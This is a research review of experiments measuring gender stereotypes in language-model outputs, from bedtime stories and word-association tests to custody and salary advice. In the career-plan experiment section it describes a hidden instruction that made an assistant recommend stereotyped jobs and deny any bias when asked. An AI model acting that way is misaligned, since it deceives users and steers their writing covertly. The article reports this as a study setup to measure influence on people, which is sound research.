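Muthukumarana and colleagues asked 16 models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, for short bedtime stories. Each request specified one of 12 narrators (such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher), one of 35 countries the family came from, and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They planned five stories per request from each model, or 67,200 in total, and had 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs. Their comparisons use the 62,711 stories for which the same model had also written at least one story with the same narrator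 and country for a child of the other sex.

The researchers then counted words from published lists, including one for agency and one for communion. Stories for daughters had 32.14 agency words per 1,000 words, and stories for sons had 34.88. Dividing one by the other gives the rate ratio:

rate ratio = 34.88 / 32.14 = 1.085

Stories for sons therefore had 8.5% more agency words. A statistical model that compared daughters and sons only within the same combination of AI model, narrator and country gave the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.8% to 9.3%. The last column of the table comes from that statistical model, so its figures can differ slightly from those obtained by dividing the two rates.

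| Type of word | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

Stories for a daughter had about six agency words on average, and stories for a son had about six and a half. A parent would be unlikely to notice the difference in one story, but over a year of nightly stories, a daughter would hear about 2,200 agency words and a son about 190 more. The experiment tested only the stories, so whether this difference affects children is unknown. Any effect may depend on how the extra words are distributed. The same average could come from a slight change in every story, or from one story in ten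 gaining five agency words because its hero leads an expedition instead of helping at home. The second seems more likely to leave an impression on a child, but the average rates don't show which happened.

Pooled across models, sons got more agency words and fewer communion words than daughters with each of the 12 narrators and each of the 35 countries. The ratio of agency words to communion words was 16% higher for sons overall. It was higher for sons in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although the small difference for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, with a ratio about 49% higher for sons. In GPT-4.1, the higher ratio came from using fewer communion words for sons, with about as many agency words as for daughters. In Gemma 3 12B, it came from using more agency words for sons, with about as many communion words.

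These figures describe what models write for girls and boys, which may differ from what they write about them. A story for a daughter can have a boy as its hero, and the word counts cover every character. If a model gives daughters more stories about a kind fox who shares his food, the count of communion words will rise even though no girl or woman in those stories cares for anyone.

### Family words and career words

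The family and career word lists most closely match the caregiver-provider stereotype, but the evidence from them is much weaker. Stories for daughters had about 93 family words per hundred stories, and stories for sons had about 90. The direction of this small difference also varied by country.

Career words appeared at more than twice the rate in stories for sons as in stories for daughters, a difference too large to be chance. But Muthukumarana and colleagues found only 320 career words in the whole collection, about 100 in stories for daughters and 220 in stories for sons. More than 99% of the stories in each group had none, and GPT-4.1 and two of the Gemma models never used one.

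The career words are rare partly because of what is on the list. Both lists come from the word association test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted. The eight career words, which *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives in full, include "corporation" and "executive" and suit an office better than a fairy tale. The eight family words include "children" but not "wife" or "son". Consider two invented sentences:

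- "The fisherman rowed out before dawn so that his children could eat."
- "His wife made soup and sat beside their sick son all night."

The fisherman provides for his family and his wife cares for it, so together the two sentences show the full stereotype. Yet his sentence contains one family word and no career words, and hers contains neither. Counting these words therefore cannot show who does what in a story.

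A comparison with human readers confirms that this is a serious problem. Three people, all aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, read 50 pairs of stories, one for a daughter and one for a son in each pair. They judged which story put more emphasis on family and domestic life, including caregiving and household duties. The readers largely agreed with each other, but their judgments had a correlation of only 0.12 with the difference in family words, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. For communion the correlation was 0.67, so that list seems to capture much of what readers notice. For agency it was 0.25, also too weak to distinguish from zero. Career words appeared only twice in the 100 stories, too few to compare.

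The 3.7% difference in family words is therefore poor evidence about caregiving. Models may give daughters many more stories about looking after people than they give sons, or no more. The readers' scores could have helped to settle this, but the paper reports how well they matched the word counts, not which stories the readers found more domestic. Using a model as the reader may not help either, because a GPT model that judged the same 50 pairs agreed only weakly with the human readers.

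### Swapping the model's internal activity

Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for where in a model the difference arises. A model processes a prompt by computing a long list of numbers for each token and updating that list in a series of layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, they recorded the numbers for the last token of the prompt after layers 7, 14 and 21. A simple program could use these numbers to identify whether the listener was a son or a daughter with at least 99.75% accuracy.

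Next, as the model prepared a story for a son, the researchers replaced these numbers at one layer with those from the matching request for a daughter, and did the same in reverse. If the numbers carry the stereotype, the son's story should become more like a daughter's. Since any disturbance might alter a story, the researchers compared each swap with a random change of the same size. They tested 96 combinations of country and narrator. None of the 12 comparisons (three layers, two directions and two types of word) showed an effect distinguishable from chance.

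This null result is fairly informative about the places they tested. Without any swap, the model used about nine fewer communion words per 1,000 in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. If the swapped numbers accounted for the whole difference, a son's story with a daughter's numbers should have gained about nine. The estimated change was slightly below zero at all three layers, and the confidence intervals excluded gains above 1.7.

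However, the result provides little evidence about the rest of the model. When a language model writes a word, it can draw on its stored activity for every earlier token, including "son" or "daughter". The researchers changed only the last token of the prompt, so the model could still get the child's gender from the earlier ones. The experiment rules out one simple account of where the difference arises, but it doesn't show that the model's internal record of gender has no effect.

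### Requests from mothers and fathers

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bedtime story depends on the parent who asks for it as well as the child it is for. It used requests such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." The parent was a mother, a father or just a parent, and the child was a daughter, a son or a child. Most requests also stated the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral wrote a total of 5,531 stories.

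Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest. Attributes related to appearance were 55% more common in stories for girls than in stories for boys. The descriptions most typical of stories for daughters included "hair", "gentle" and "loving", while those for sons included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". These correlations were weak, with none above 0.14. None of the most typical words for either sex concerned paid work, housework or childcare. "Family" was a typical description in stories for Latino and Jewish parents, but not in stories for daughters.

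The parent's role made little difference. When a father asked, the main character was slightly more often "decisive", "wise" or a "protector", and when a mother asked, slightly more often "loved", "soft" or "tiny", but the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.06. Rooein and colleagues trained a program to predict details of the request from the story. It identified the parent's role 40.9% of the time, compared with a baseline of 33.4% for always giving the most common answer. It identified the child's gender 57.7% of the time, against the same baseline, even after the researchers removed the words "girl", "boy" and "child" from the text.

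Muthukumarana and colleagues found something similar when they compared female narrators (mothers, grandmothers, aunts and older sisters) with their male counterparts. Sons got 7.5% more agency words than daughters from female narrators and 9.6% more from male ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between sons and daughters clearly depended on the narrator's gender only for sociability words, where sons got 11% fewer than daughters from female narrators and 18% fewer from male ones.

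So models adjust a story to the child more than to the parent, but neither experiment measured what mothers and fathers do in the stories. A story requested by a father may still show a mother staying home with her children.

### Stories in eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Three small models wrote 349,920 stories from requests that combined 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parent roles and three child genders. A larger model listed the adjectives for each main character and the places in each story. Human checkers found that the stories at least partly supported about 86% of the entries they examined.

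Stories by one of the models, Qwen 3 8B, mentioned forests and rivers more often for boys, and kitchens and gardens more often for girls. The kitchen is the closest any of these story experiments comes to housework, but a list of places doesn't show whether the cook is the girl, her mother or her father. "Garden" is even harder to interpret, because it was also typical of stories for wealthy families, where it probably suggests leisure.

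Words related to work appeared in the comparison of social classes, where "market" and "diligent" were typical of stories for working-class families and "creative" was typical of stories for wealthy ones. Ouyang and colleagues mostly examined class and gender separately, so their results cannot show whether fathers go to the market and mothers stay home in working-class stories. They also varied whether a mother or a father made the request but report no comparison between the two.

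In every language, both of the larger story-writing models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, used descriptions related to communion more often in stories for girls than in stories for boys. Other patterns depended on the language and the model. Llama linked boys with agency most strongly in Japanese and Spanish, while Qwen linked boys with intellect most consistently in Arabic and Russian. Grammatical gender might explain some of this variation, but it is not enough on its own to strengthen the stereotype. Llama's descriptions of girls and boys differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which mark gender on many words, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but Qwen's did not.

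Results in English may therefore not hold in other languages, although the link between girls and communion seems fairly general. The evidence is weakest for Swahili, because only 49% of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic language check. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference in its descriptions. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, so its low score is not a sign of successful debiasing.

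### Requests that name a trait instead of a gender

Researchers can also reverse the experiment by naming a trait in the request and letting the model choose the characters' sex. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 very simple children's stories from two GPT-4o models and three DeepSeek-R1 models. Some requests named no trait, while others named one, two or six from a list that included "caring", "gossiping", "leadership" and "reckless", along with happy, neutral and bad endings. Psychological research had linked most of these with one sex.

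For each story, the researchers counted male and female names, pronouns and other gendered words, and calculated

gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

When no trait was given, the average gap was between 0.39 and 0.47 in four of the five models, so 69% to 73% of the gendered words were male. The fifth, the smallest DeepSeek model, wrote stories with a nearly even split, but they also received the lowest quality ratings.

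Naming a single trait reduced the gap in those four models, on average across all the traits. Stereotypically female traits reduced it and stereotypically male traits increased it, although the increase in the two GPT-4o models could be due to chance. Masoudian and colleagues interpret the average reduction as evidence that naming a trait reduces male bias, but only the requests that named a trait included an instruction to write about humans. Some of the reduction could come from that instruction, for example if a model tends to call animals "he".

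Comparing one trait with another avoids this problem, since all those requests included the instruction. In GPT-4o's stories, the male share of gendered words was about 15 percentage points higher for stereotypically male traits than for stereotypically female ones. "Caring" lowered the male share fairly reliably. Averaged across models, 69% of the stories about caring had a lower male share than the model's usual level without a trait. Women were not necessarily in the majority in those stories, because the usual level was so high.

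The experiment measures the presence of each gender in a story, not the characters' roles, as the researchers acknowledge. In one of GPT-4o's stories, on the theme of mentorship, an old man called Sam teaches children to draw, count and read in his big, warm house. The gender count classes this as a male story but doesn't record that a man is looking after children, which goes against the stereotype. A story about caring could also be full of female words because a girl is ill and her father nurses her. No trait on the list concerned earning money, so the experiment tests the provider half of the stereotype even less directly.

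### Care and pay in advice

Experiments on advice have tested stereotypes about care and earning more directly. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a Czech couple's divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the children's time. One parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking, debt or violence. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent 1 and Parent 2.

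In GPT-5 nano's answers, Eve usually kept more time with the children than Adam did when each had the same problem. The gap was largest for violence between the parents. Eve kept an average of 22% of the children's time after hitting Adam, while Adam kept 2% after hitting Eve. The two parents differed in more than gender, because Eve had taken parental leave and earned less in every version. But with neutral labels, Parent 2, who had the same history as Eve, kept only 5%, while Parent 1 kept 15%, so the family's circumstances alone do not explain Eve's advantage. The figures are rough, since each average comes from at most 20 answers and the answers varied widely.

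The most direct test of both halves of the stereotype is in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026). In 6,000 open-ended requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, the candidates differed only in whether they said they were women or men, and none mentioned children. Women received 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support and 69% of the suggestions to ask for parental leave. Men received 61% of the suggestions to ask for stock options or other shares in the company.

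Born and colleagues then sent 80,000 requests to four models, asking them to rank 25 terms of employment by priority and changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. The odds of giving parental leave a higher priority were 2.26 times as high for women as for men, while for stock options they were 0.61 times as high. The researchers also had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each term with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The more a term suggested caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men, with a correlation of 0.71. This pattern appeared in all four models.

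In a ranking, moving parental leave up must move something else down, so care and pay compete. The open-ended advice had no such constraint and still differed by gender on both, so the ranking task did not create the pattern. The advice was biased by the standard of equal treatment, because the candidates had given no sign of what they wanted. That is true even though some women do want help with childcare more than they want shares, and a model that assumed so might be right more often than not.

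The models also told men to ask for more money. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose bedtime stories also differed most between sons and daughters, had the largest average difference, at $15,915. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. Hossain and colleagues also found that it wrote nearly identical career plans for women and men, though they had told it to ignore gender stereotypes. These two matches are too few to show that a model's bias in one task predicts its bias in another.

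## Tests that make a model choose between home and work

More than 99% of the bedtime stories in Muthukumarana and colleagues' experiment contained no career words, so they showed little about who earns the money. Other researchers avoid this problem by giving the model two people and making it choose which one goes with the word "office", which should run a workshop or which is right in a quarrel about childcare. Every answer then bears on the stereotype, and a program can score thousands of them. The drawback is that these tests force choices that might never come up in an ordinary story.

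### Sorting words between two names

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. Their word association test gives the model a shuffled list with equal numbers of career words and family words, such as "office" and "wedding". The model writes "Julia" or "Ben" after each word. The score is

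bias = Ben's share of the career words + Julia's share of the family words − 1

Suppose there are seven words of each kind, and the model gives six of the career words to Ben and five of the family words to Julia:

6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57

A model that gave Ben every career word and Julia every family word would score 1, and the reverse would score −1. Assigning each word by coin toss would produce a score of 0.57 or more in about 3% of lists. A single list with that score is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype, but an average of 0.57 over many lists would be strong evidence.

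The formula printed in the paper differs slightly because it divides by the number of words each name receives. In this example, Julia receives six words, five of them about family, and Ben receives eight, six of them about careers, so the score is 5/6 + 6/8 − 1, or 0.58. Bai and colleagues' worked example uses the simpler division by seven. Both versions measure which kind of word each name receives more than how often each name appears. If Ben receives six of the seven words on each list, the score is zero, even though Julia receives only one word from each.

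Bai and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2. On average, the models linked women's names with home and men's names with careers, a bias the researchers call moderate. Across all the stereotypes they tested, larger models tended to show more bias. GPT-4 had seemed almost unbiased on older tests. It answered "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a stereotyped guess, and it usually disagreed with openly sexist statements, such as that women are bad at managing people. Both results are possible because a model can learn to reject sexist statements and still keep the word associations it learned in pretraining.

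A weak association can still produce a high score, depending on how the software chooses between the names. If a model gives "Ben" a probability of 55% after every career word and "Julia" 55% after every family word, the average score will be 0.10 if the software draws names at random using these probabilities, but 1 if it always takes the more likely name. The model also can't answer "either" or "both".

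### Choosing who runs a workshop

Bai and colleagues also tested whether these associations affect decisions. In one task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple who will run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It then suggests which workshop each should lead. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. Six of the other seven models showed a similar bias, but the smallest version of Llama 2 did not.

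This task is closer to a story than a word list is, because the model decides what each person does. But Julia and Ben are both running workshops. Julia is not looking after anyone, and nothing suggests that either of them stays at home or earns less. The result fits a belief that weddings are for women and management is for men, which is only part of the caregiver-provider stereotype.

The bias was weaker when GPT-4 wrote a profile of one person at a time and answered yes or no. In an example from Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 said yes to girls and women studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. The bias was larger when it had to divide the two subjects between a female and a male student.

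Such a difference can arise because a forced choice can turn a small preference into a large one. Suppose a model would approve Ben for the management workshop 100% of the time and Julia 91% of the time. Judged separately, both would nearly always be approved. But if only one of them can go and the model always picks the person with the higher approval rate, it will pick Ben every time.

In GPT-4, the word test also predicted decisions. Across all 21 stereotypes in the study, which also covered race, religion and health, each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it made the decision with its own word pairings in view. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may give Julia the wedding workshop only because that matches what it wrote.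 The decision tasks also closely resembled the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the result applies to ordinary use. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar link in ten models that made medical decisions, so it is probably not limited to GPT-4 or to workshops.

### Counting the reasoning behind each answer

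People taking the Implicit Association Test tend to respond more slowly when asked to pair concepts in a way that goes against a stereotype. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) looked for an equivalent in reasoning models by counting the tokens in the intermediate steps the models write before answering.

They told the model which pairing to use, which Bai and colleagues did not do. One version of the prompt instructed it always to put men under "career" and women under "family", and the other reversed this. The model then sorted one name, such as Steve. They sent each model 640 requests, one for each combination of the 16 names, 20 wordings and two versions. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per answer.

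| Model | Men with career, women with family | Men with family, women with career | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 69.8 | 98.6 | +41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177.3 | 209.0 | +18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.6 | 108.4 | +16% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 175.1 | 180.7 | +3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 280.3 | 213.2 | −24% |

Four of the five models wrote more when the instruction went against the stereotype, although the difference for Qwen was small. OpenAI reports o3-mini's tokens only in multiples of 64, so that model's figures are rough.

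The extra tokens may have little to do with gender itself. All five models also wrote more when they had to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Models seem to need more reasoning to follow any instruction that contradicts common patterns in their training text. If so, they would still have learned to associate men with careers and women with families, as they had learned to associate flowers with pleasant words.

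Lee and Lai think safety training probably explains why Claude differed. Across all ten of their tests, Claude discussed whether the task involved bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. Claude sometimes named the Implicit Association Test, but recognising the test doesn't fully explain the reversal. It named the test more often when the pairing went against the stereotype, and its reasoning about careers and families was shorter for those pairings. Refusals don't explain the reversal either, because Claude refused only nine of the 640 requests about careers and families, and the researchers left those out.

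A user who asks for a story about a father at home would see the story, not the number of reasoning tokens. The test is therefore evidence of what the models have learned, but not of what they write when nobody tells them which role to give each sex. Results conflict on whether reasoning weakens the stereotype. Apsel and Jones found that it reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, while Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

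### Sentences about men as providers

Word lists test words like "office" and "wedding" without showing what a person does with them. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEST, a test that uses whole sentences. With help from gender researchers, the team chose 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. Five professional translators then wrote first-person sentences for each stereotype. Of the 3,565 sentences the team kept, 256 concern the stereotype that women are empathetic and caring, and 222 the stereotype that men are providers.

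The English sentences don't reveal the speaker's sex, so the test adds it. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, an article by the linguist and computer scientist Jacqueline Rowe, gives this pair:

- "I vacuumed the entire house," she said.
- "I vacuumed the entire house," he said.

If a model gives a sentence about vacuuming a higher probability with "she said" than with "he said", it associates vacuuming with women. Some languages don't need "he said" or "she said" for this test, because the verb shows the speaker's gender. In Polish, "I vacuumed" is "odkurzyłem" when a man says it and "odkurzyłam" when a woman does.

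Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, translated the sentences by machine into 29 other European languages and tested 24 models. For each pair they calculated

male score = *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *m* and *f* are the average probabilities per token of the man's and the woman's version. Averaging over every token makes the scores look small. If a model finds the man's version of a ten-token sentence twice as likely as the woman's, *m* is only about 7% larger than *f*, and the score is 0.52. Models also tend to prefer masculine forms whatever the sentence is about, partly because those forms are more common in the training text. Rowe and colleagues therefore compared the stereotypes with each other instead of treating 0.5 as neutral.

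The models associated women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes. These associations match part of the caregiver-provider stereotype. Empathy is a communal trait, and the sentences on neatness include housework such as vacuuming. Professionalism relates to paid work, but not to supporting others financially.

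The sentences on men as providers were an exception, because in most languages the models treated them as neutral or associated them more with women. The only other exceptions were the stereotypes that men are sexual and that women are weak. Rowe and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen 2.5 model, and these three stereotypes were the only ones that did not strengthen with size.

In the GENDER.ED article, Rowe suggests that the models may not have learned these stereotypes strongly, or may confuse them with something else. For example, so much text sexualises women that a sentence about a man's sexual appetite could seem female. The article doesn't say what might interfere with the provider sentences, but Pikuliak and colleagues found a likely candidate in family words, such as "children", "kids" or "partner". They picked out 166 sentences that express stereotypes about men but contain one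 of these words. The table shows the average ratio of the probability of a male speaker to that of a female speaker. Only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Models | All male stereotypes | Male stereotypes with family words | All female stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, text-generating | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| English, gap-filling | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slavic languages, gap-filling | 1.47 | 1.27 | 1.20 |

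In English, a family word was enough to make a sentence about a male stereotype look like one about a female stereotype. In the Slavic languages, it removed most of the difference between the two.

A sentence about providing for a family almost has to mention the family, as in the invented example "I work overtime so that my children can go to university." If "work overtime" makes a male speaker more likely and "children" makes a female speaker more likely, the two effects may cancel out. The model would then seem neutral about providers because it associates work with men and children with women. The strongly male result for professionalism fits this explanation, since it suggests that the models do favour a man when work is mentioned without children.

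Pikuliak and colleagues don't report how many of the 166 sentences are about providers, so the explanation remains unproven. It may also be that people who write in the first person about supporting their children are often mothers. A test could keep the mention of children and change the activity, for example by comparing the overtime sentence with "I cook every evening so that my children eat well." If the models favoured a man more in the overtime sentence, they would be associating earning for a family with men, even if they leaned towards a woman in both.

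The neutral result doesn't hold for every kind of system either. When Pikuliak and colleagues used programs to translate the English sentences into Slavic languages, which often required choosing the speaker's gender, the provider sentences stayed on the male side of the ranking. EuroGEST is therefore better evidence that models associate empathy and housework with women than that they lack a stereotype about providers.

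### Judging disputes between spouses

The provider sentences describe one person at a time, but couples usually have to divide care and earning between them. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) described 29 disagreements between married couples to 13 models and asked which spouse was right. The disagreements were about childcare, chores, cooking, money, friends and similar matters. Only the spouses' names hinted at their sex. They gave each pair of names in both orders because some models tended to choose whichever name came first.

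Every model sided with women more often than with men. The bias score that Levy and colleagues use runs from −2 to 2, and it converts into a percentage:

share of disputes the woman wins = 50% + 25% × score

Llama 2 70B, the least biased model, favored the woman in about 55% of disputes between a woman and a man, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 82% for text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. On average across the models, women won 67% of disputes about childcare and 66% of those about chores, but only 59% of those about money or cooking.

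Levy and colleagues suggest that the models treat marriage and the household as women's domain because people associate both more with women. The figures for childcare and chores fit this idea, but those for cooking do not, and women's largest advantage was in disputes about friends, at 71%. Most of these topics had only two to four disputes, so the differences between topics may depend on the particular stories. A preference for women in any kind of argument would also explain the overall result, and the experiment included no disputes outside marriage for comparison.

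In 16 of the disputes, the couple had a traditional arrangement. In one, the first spouse insists that the second stay at home with the children, but the second wants the option to work. Most models showed less gender bias in these disputes than in the 13 egalitarian ones, the opposite of what Levy and colleagues expected. They also tended to side with the spouse in the wife's traditional role, whether that spouse had a woman's name or a man's.

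In the example, that spouse wants a job, so siding with them doesn't favour the traditional division of labour. The models may have done so because the other spouse was giving orders. In another of the traditional disputes, one spouse comes home drunk and wants sex and the other does not, and a model could side with the second for reasons unrelated to housework. The experiment is good evidence that models are more likely to side with a spouse who has a woman's name, but it doesn't establish which role they associate with women.

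### Dividing children's time after a divorce

A custody decision determines who cares for the children. Harašta and colleagues gave four models a Czech divorce case. The table shows the percentage of the children's time that a parent with a problem kept, averaged over nine problems.

| Model | Adam has the problem | Eve has the problem | Parent 1 has the problem | Parent 2 has the problem | Extra advantage with names |
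|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 points |

Eve did better than Adam in all four models. Her parental leave and lower income could explain part of this, and Parent 2 has the same leave and lower income, so the last column subtracts Parent 2's advantage over Parent 1 from Eve's advantage over Adam. No advantage remains for Eve in Llama 3.3, but some does in the other three models. The comparison may still miss part of the bias, because a model could guess from the parental leave that Parent 2 is the mother.

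The largest figure, for Claude Haiku 4.5, may be an error. A parent who hit the other parent kept 68% of the children's time when named Eve, 27% when named Adam and 30% when called Parent 2. It would be strange for a model to respond to a mother's violence by giving her most of the care. Claude may sometimes have given the two parents' shares in the wrong order. If the 68% was Adam's share, Eve kept 32%, close to Parent 2's 30%. The same correction would reduce Eve's share from 60% to 40% when she restricted the children's social contacts, close to Parent 2's 38%.

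This is hard to check because Harašta and colleagues generally did not save the models' full answers. GPT-5 nano's large gap for violence between the parents could have the same problem. Its answers gave Eve an average of 22% of the children's time, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, which is possible only if some gave her more than half.

If the advantage for Eve is real, it violates equal treatment and Czech law, which is neutral between mothers and fathers. It would still point in the same direction as court practice, since Czech courts in 2024 gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases and custody to both parents in 27.4%. The researchers also asked the models about child support, which would test the provider half of the stereotype, but their first results cover only how the children's time is divided.

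### Whether short tests predict longer text

In all these tests the model answers with a word, a name or a number, but people often ask chatbots for several paragraphs. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether results from short tests carry over to longer text. They took three short tests of gender and occupation from earlier research and built matching measures for three kinds of longer text: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Across seven models, they found no correspondence between the two sets of results. A model that looked fair on the short tests was not reliably fair in its stories. This is almost certainly the comparison that Muthukumarana and colleagues cite, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

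With only seven models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. The tests also concerned occupations, and the result might differ for childcare or housework. Still, a short test could replace reading stories only if the two were strongly correlated, and Lum and colleagues found no sign of a strong correlation.

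Bai and colleagues argue for forced choices. They suggest that recent models are still biased but look unbiased on many tests because those tests fail to measure the bias. A model that has learned to avoid sexist statements will avoid them in open-ended text too, and only a task that seems harmless, such as dividing up a word list, will reveal what it has learned. Some stories contain the same kind of choice, such as which parent gets up when a baby wakes.

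Many stories and requests for advice involve no choice between home and work, and a forced test cannot show how often one arises. The stereotype can also appear in open text, as Born and colleagues found in open-ended advice to job candidates. They measured the advice a user would receive, so their result doesn't depend on an assumption about how an association turns into behaviour.

Bai and colleagues and Lum and colleagues made different comparisons, so their findings are compatible. Bai and colleagues found that, within GPT-4, stronger associations went with more stereotyped decisions. Lum and colleagues asked whether the models with the most biased test scores also wrote the most biased text. A word association test could correctly show that GPT-4 links women more strongly with home than with music, and still not show whether its stories are more stereotyped than Claude's. Testing a remedy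 also requires a comparison between models, the one before the change and the one after it. The model's word association score could fall from 0.57 to zero while mothers, rather than fathers, still stay at home in its stories.

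## Experiments with people who write with a biased model

People often use a chatbot's text as a draft or a source of ideas. A stereotype in that text may disappear as they edit, or it may remain in what they publish. Researchers can test which happens by comparing people who write with a biased model to people who do the same task without one.

### Career plans for women and men

Hossain and colleagues first tested career plans that Llama 3.3 70B wrote on its own, then had 123 undergraduates write such plans. Each student read a short biography of a fictional graduate and wrote at least 200 words about a suitable career, the graduate's strengths, how the graduate would work best and the difficulties they might face. Every biography described two agentic experiences, such as launching a photography business, and two communal ones, such as counselling new students. About half the students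 read about a man and half about a woman, and only the name and pronouns differed.

Forty students wrote without AI. The others worked in a laboratory with no access to other AI tools and had to send Llama 3 to 15 messages. For 42 of these students, a hidden instruction described men as naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. It told Llama to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female ones for women, and to deny any bias if asked. The other 41 used Llama with its earlier instruction to avoid stereotypes.

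In the table, the agency score is the share of agentic sentences. A plan matches the stereotype if people of the graduate's sex hold more than 60% of such jobs in the United States.

| Help with the plan | Agency, man | Agency, woman | Gap | Plans matching the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Assistant told to avoid stereotypes | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
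| Assistant told to stereotype | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

Plans for women were clearly less agentic when students used the stereotyping assistant than in either of the other groups, while plans for men changed little. The model had produced a gap of 0.343 when given the same instruction without a student involved. The students therefore seem to have weakened the bias without removing it.

Their gap was still about twice as large as the gap in plans written without AI, but this increase could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is roughly −0.02 to 0.27. The difference between the two assistants is more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.34. It is also the better test of whether a stereotype transfers, because both groups wrote with AI and only the hidden instruction differed.

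The last column of the table is harder to interpret, because about half the plans would match the stereotype even if every student recommended a job with a clear male majority to women and men alike. The results for each sex are more informative. With the stereotyping assistant, 70% of plans for women recommended a job with a clear female majority, compared with 15% with the other assistant. For men, the share of plans recommending a job with a clear male majority rose only from 62% to 74%.

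The female-majority jobs that students suggested included counsellor, event planner and human resources manager. These are all paid jobs, and the task didn't mention children or housework. The experiment therefore shows that a biased assistant can change the kind of work people recommend to women and the traits they emphasise, but it doesn't show that the assistant leads them to portray women as carers at home.

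Some students may have copied the assistant's text. Students in both groups rated its influence on their writing at about 4 out of 5, and one way of working listed in the questionnaire was to ask the AI for a complete plan and then edit it. Copying would still spread the stereotype, but it would be little evidence of what the students believed.

No student reported anything unusual about the suggestions, although the question was optional. Each student saw only one biography, which would have made the bias hard to spot. Recommending counselling to a woman who has counselled new students looks sensible to someone who hasn't seen the plan for a man with the same record.

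Hossain and colleagues did not test an assistant without instructions about gender, which would be closer to an ordinary chatbot. Their biased instruction roughly halved the agency score of the model's own plans for women, from 0.591 to 0.288. It is unknown how much of a weaker, unprompted bias would remain in students' writing.

### When writers already share the stereotype

A biased model may add little if people would have written the same stereotype without it. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied the suggested words that appear above a phone's keyboard. They asked 414 people to write seven short stories each from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Seventy-four people saw no suggestions, and the other 340 saw up to three possible next words at a time from a Llama 2 model. They instructed the model to follow a stereotype in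 some stories and go against it in others, so it might steer the writer towards a male doctor in one story and a female president in the next.

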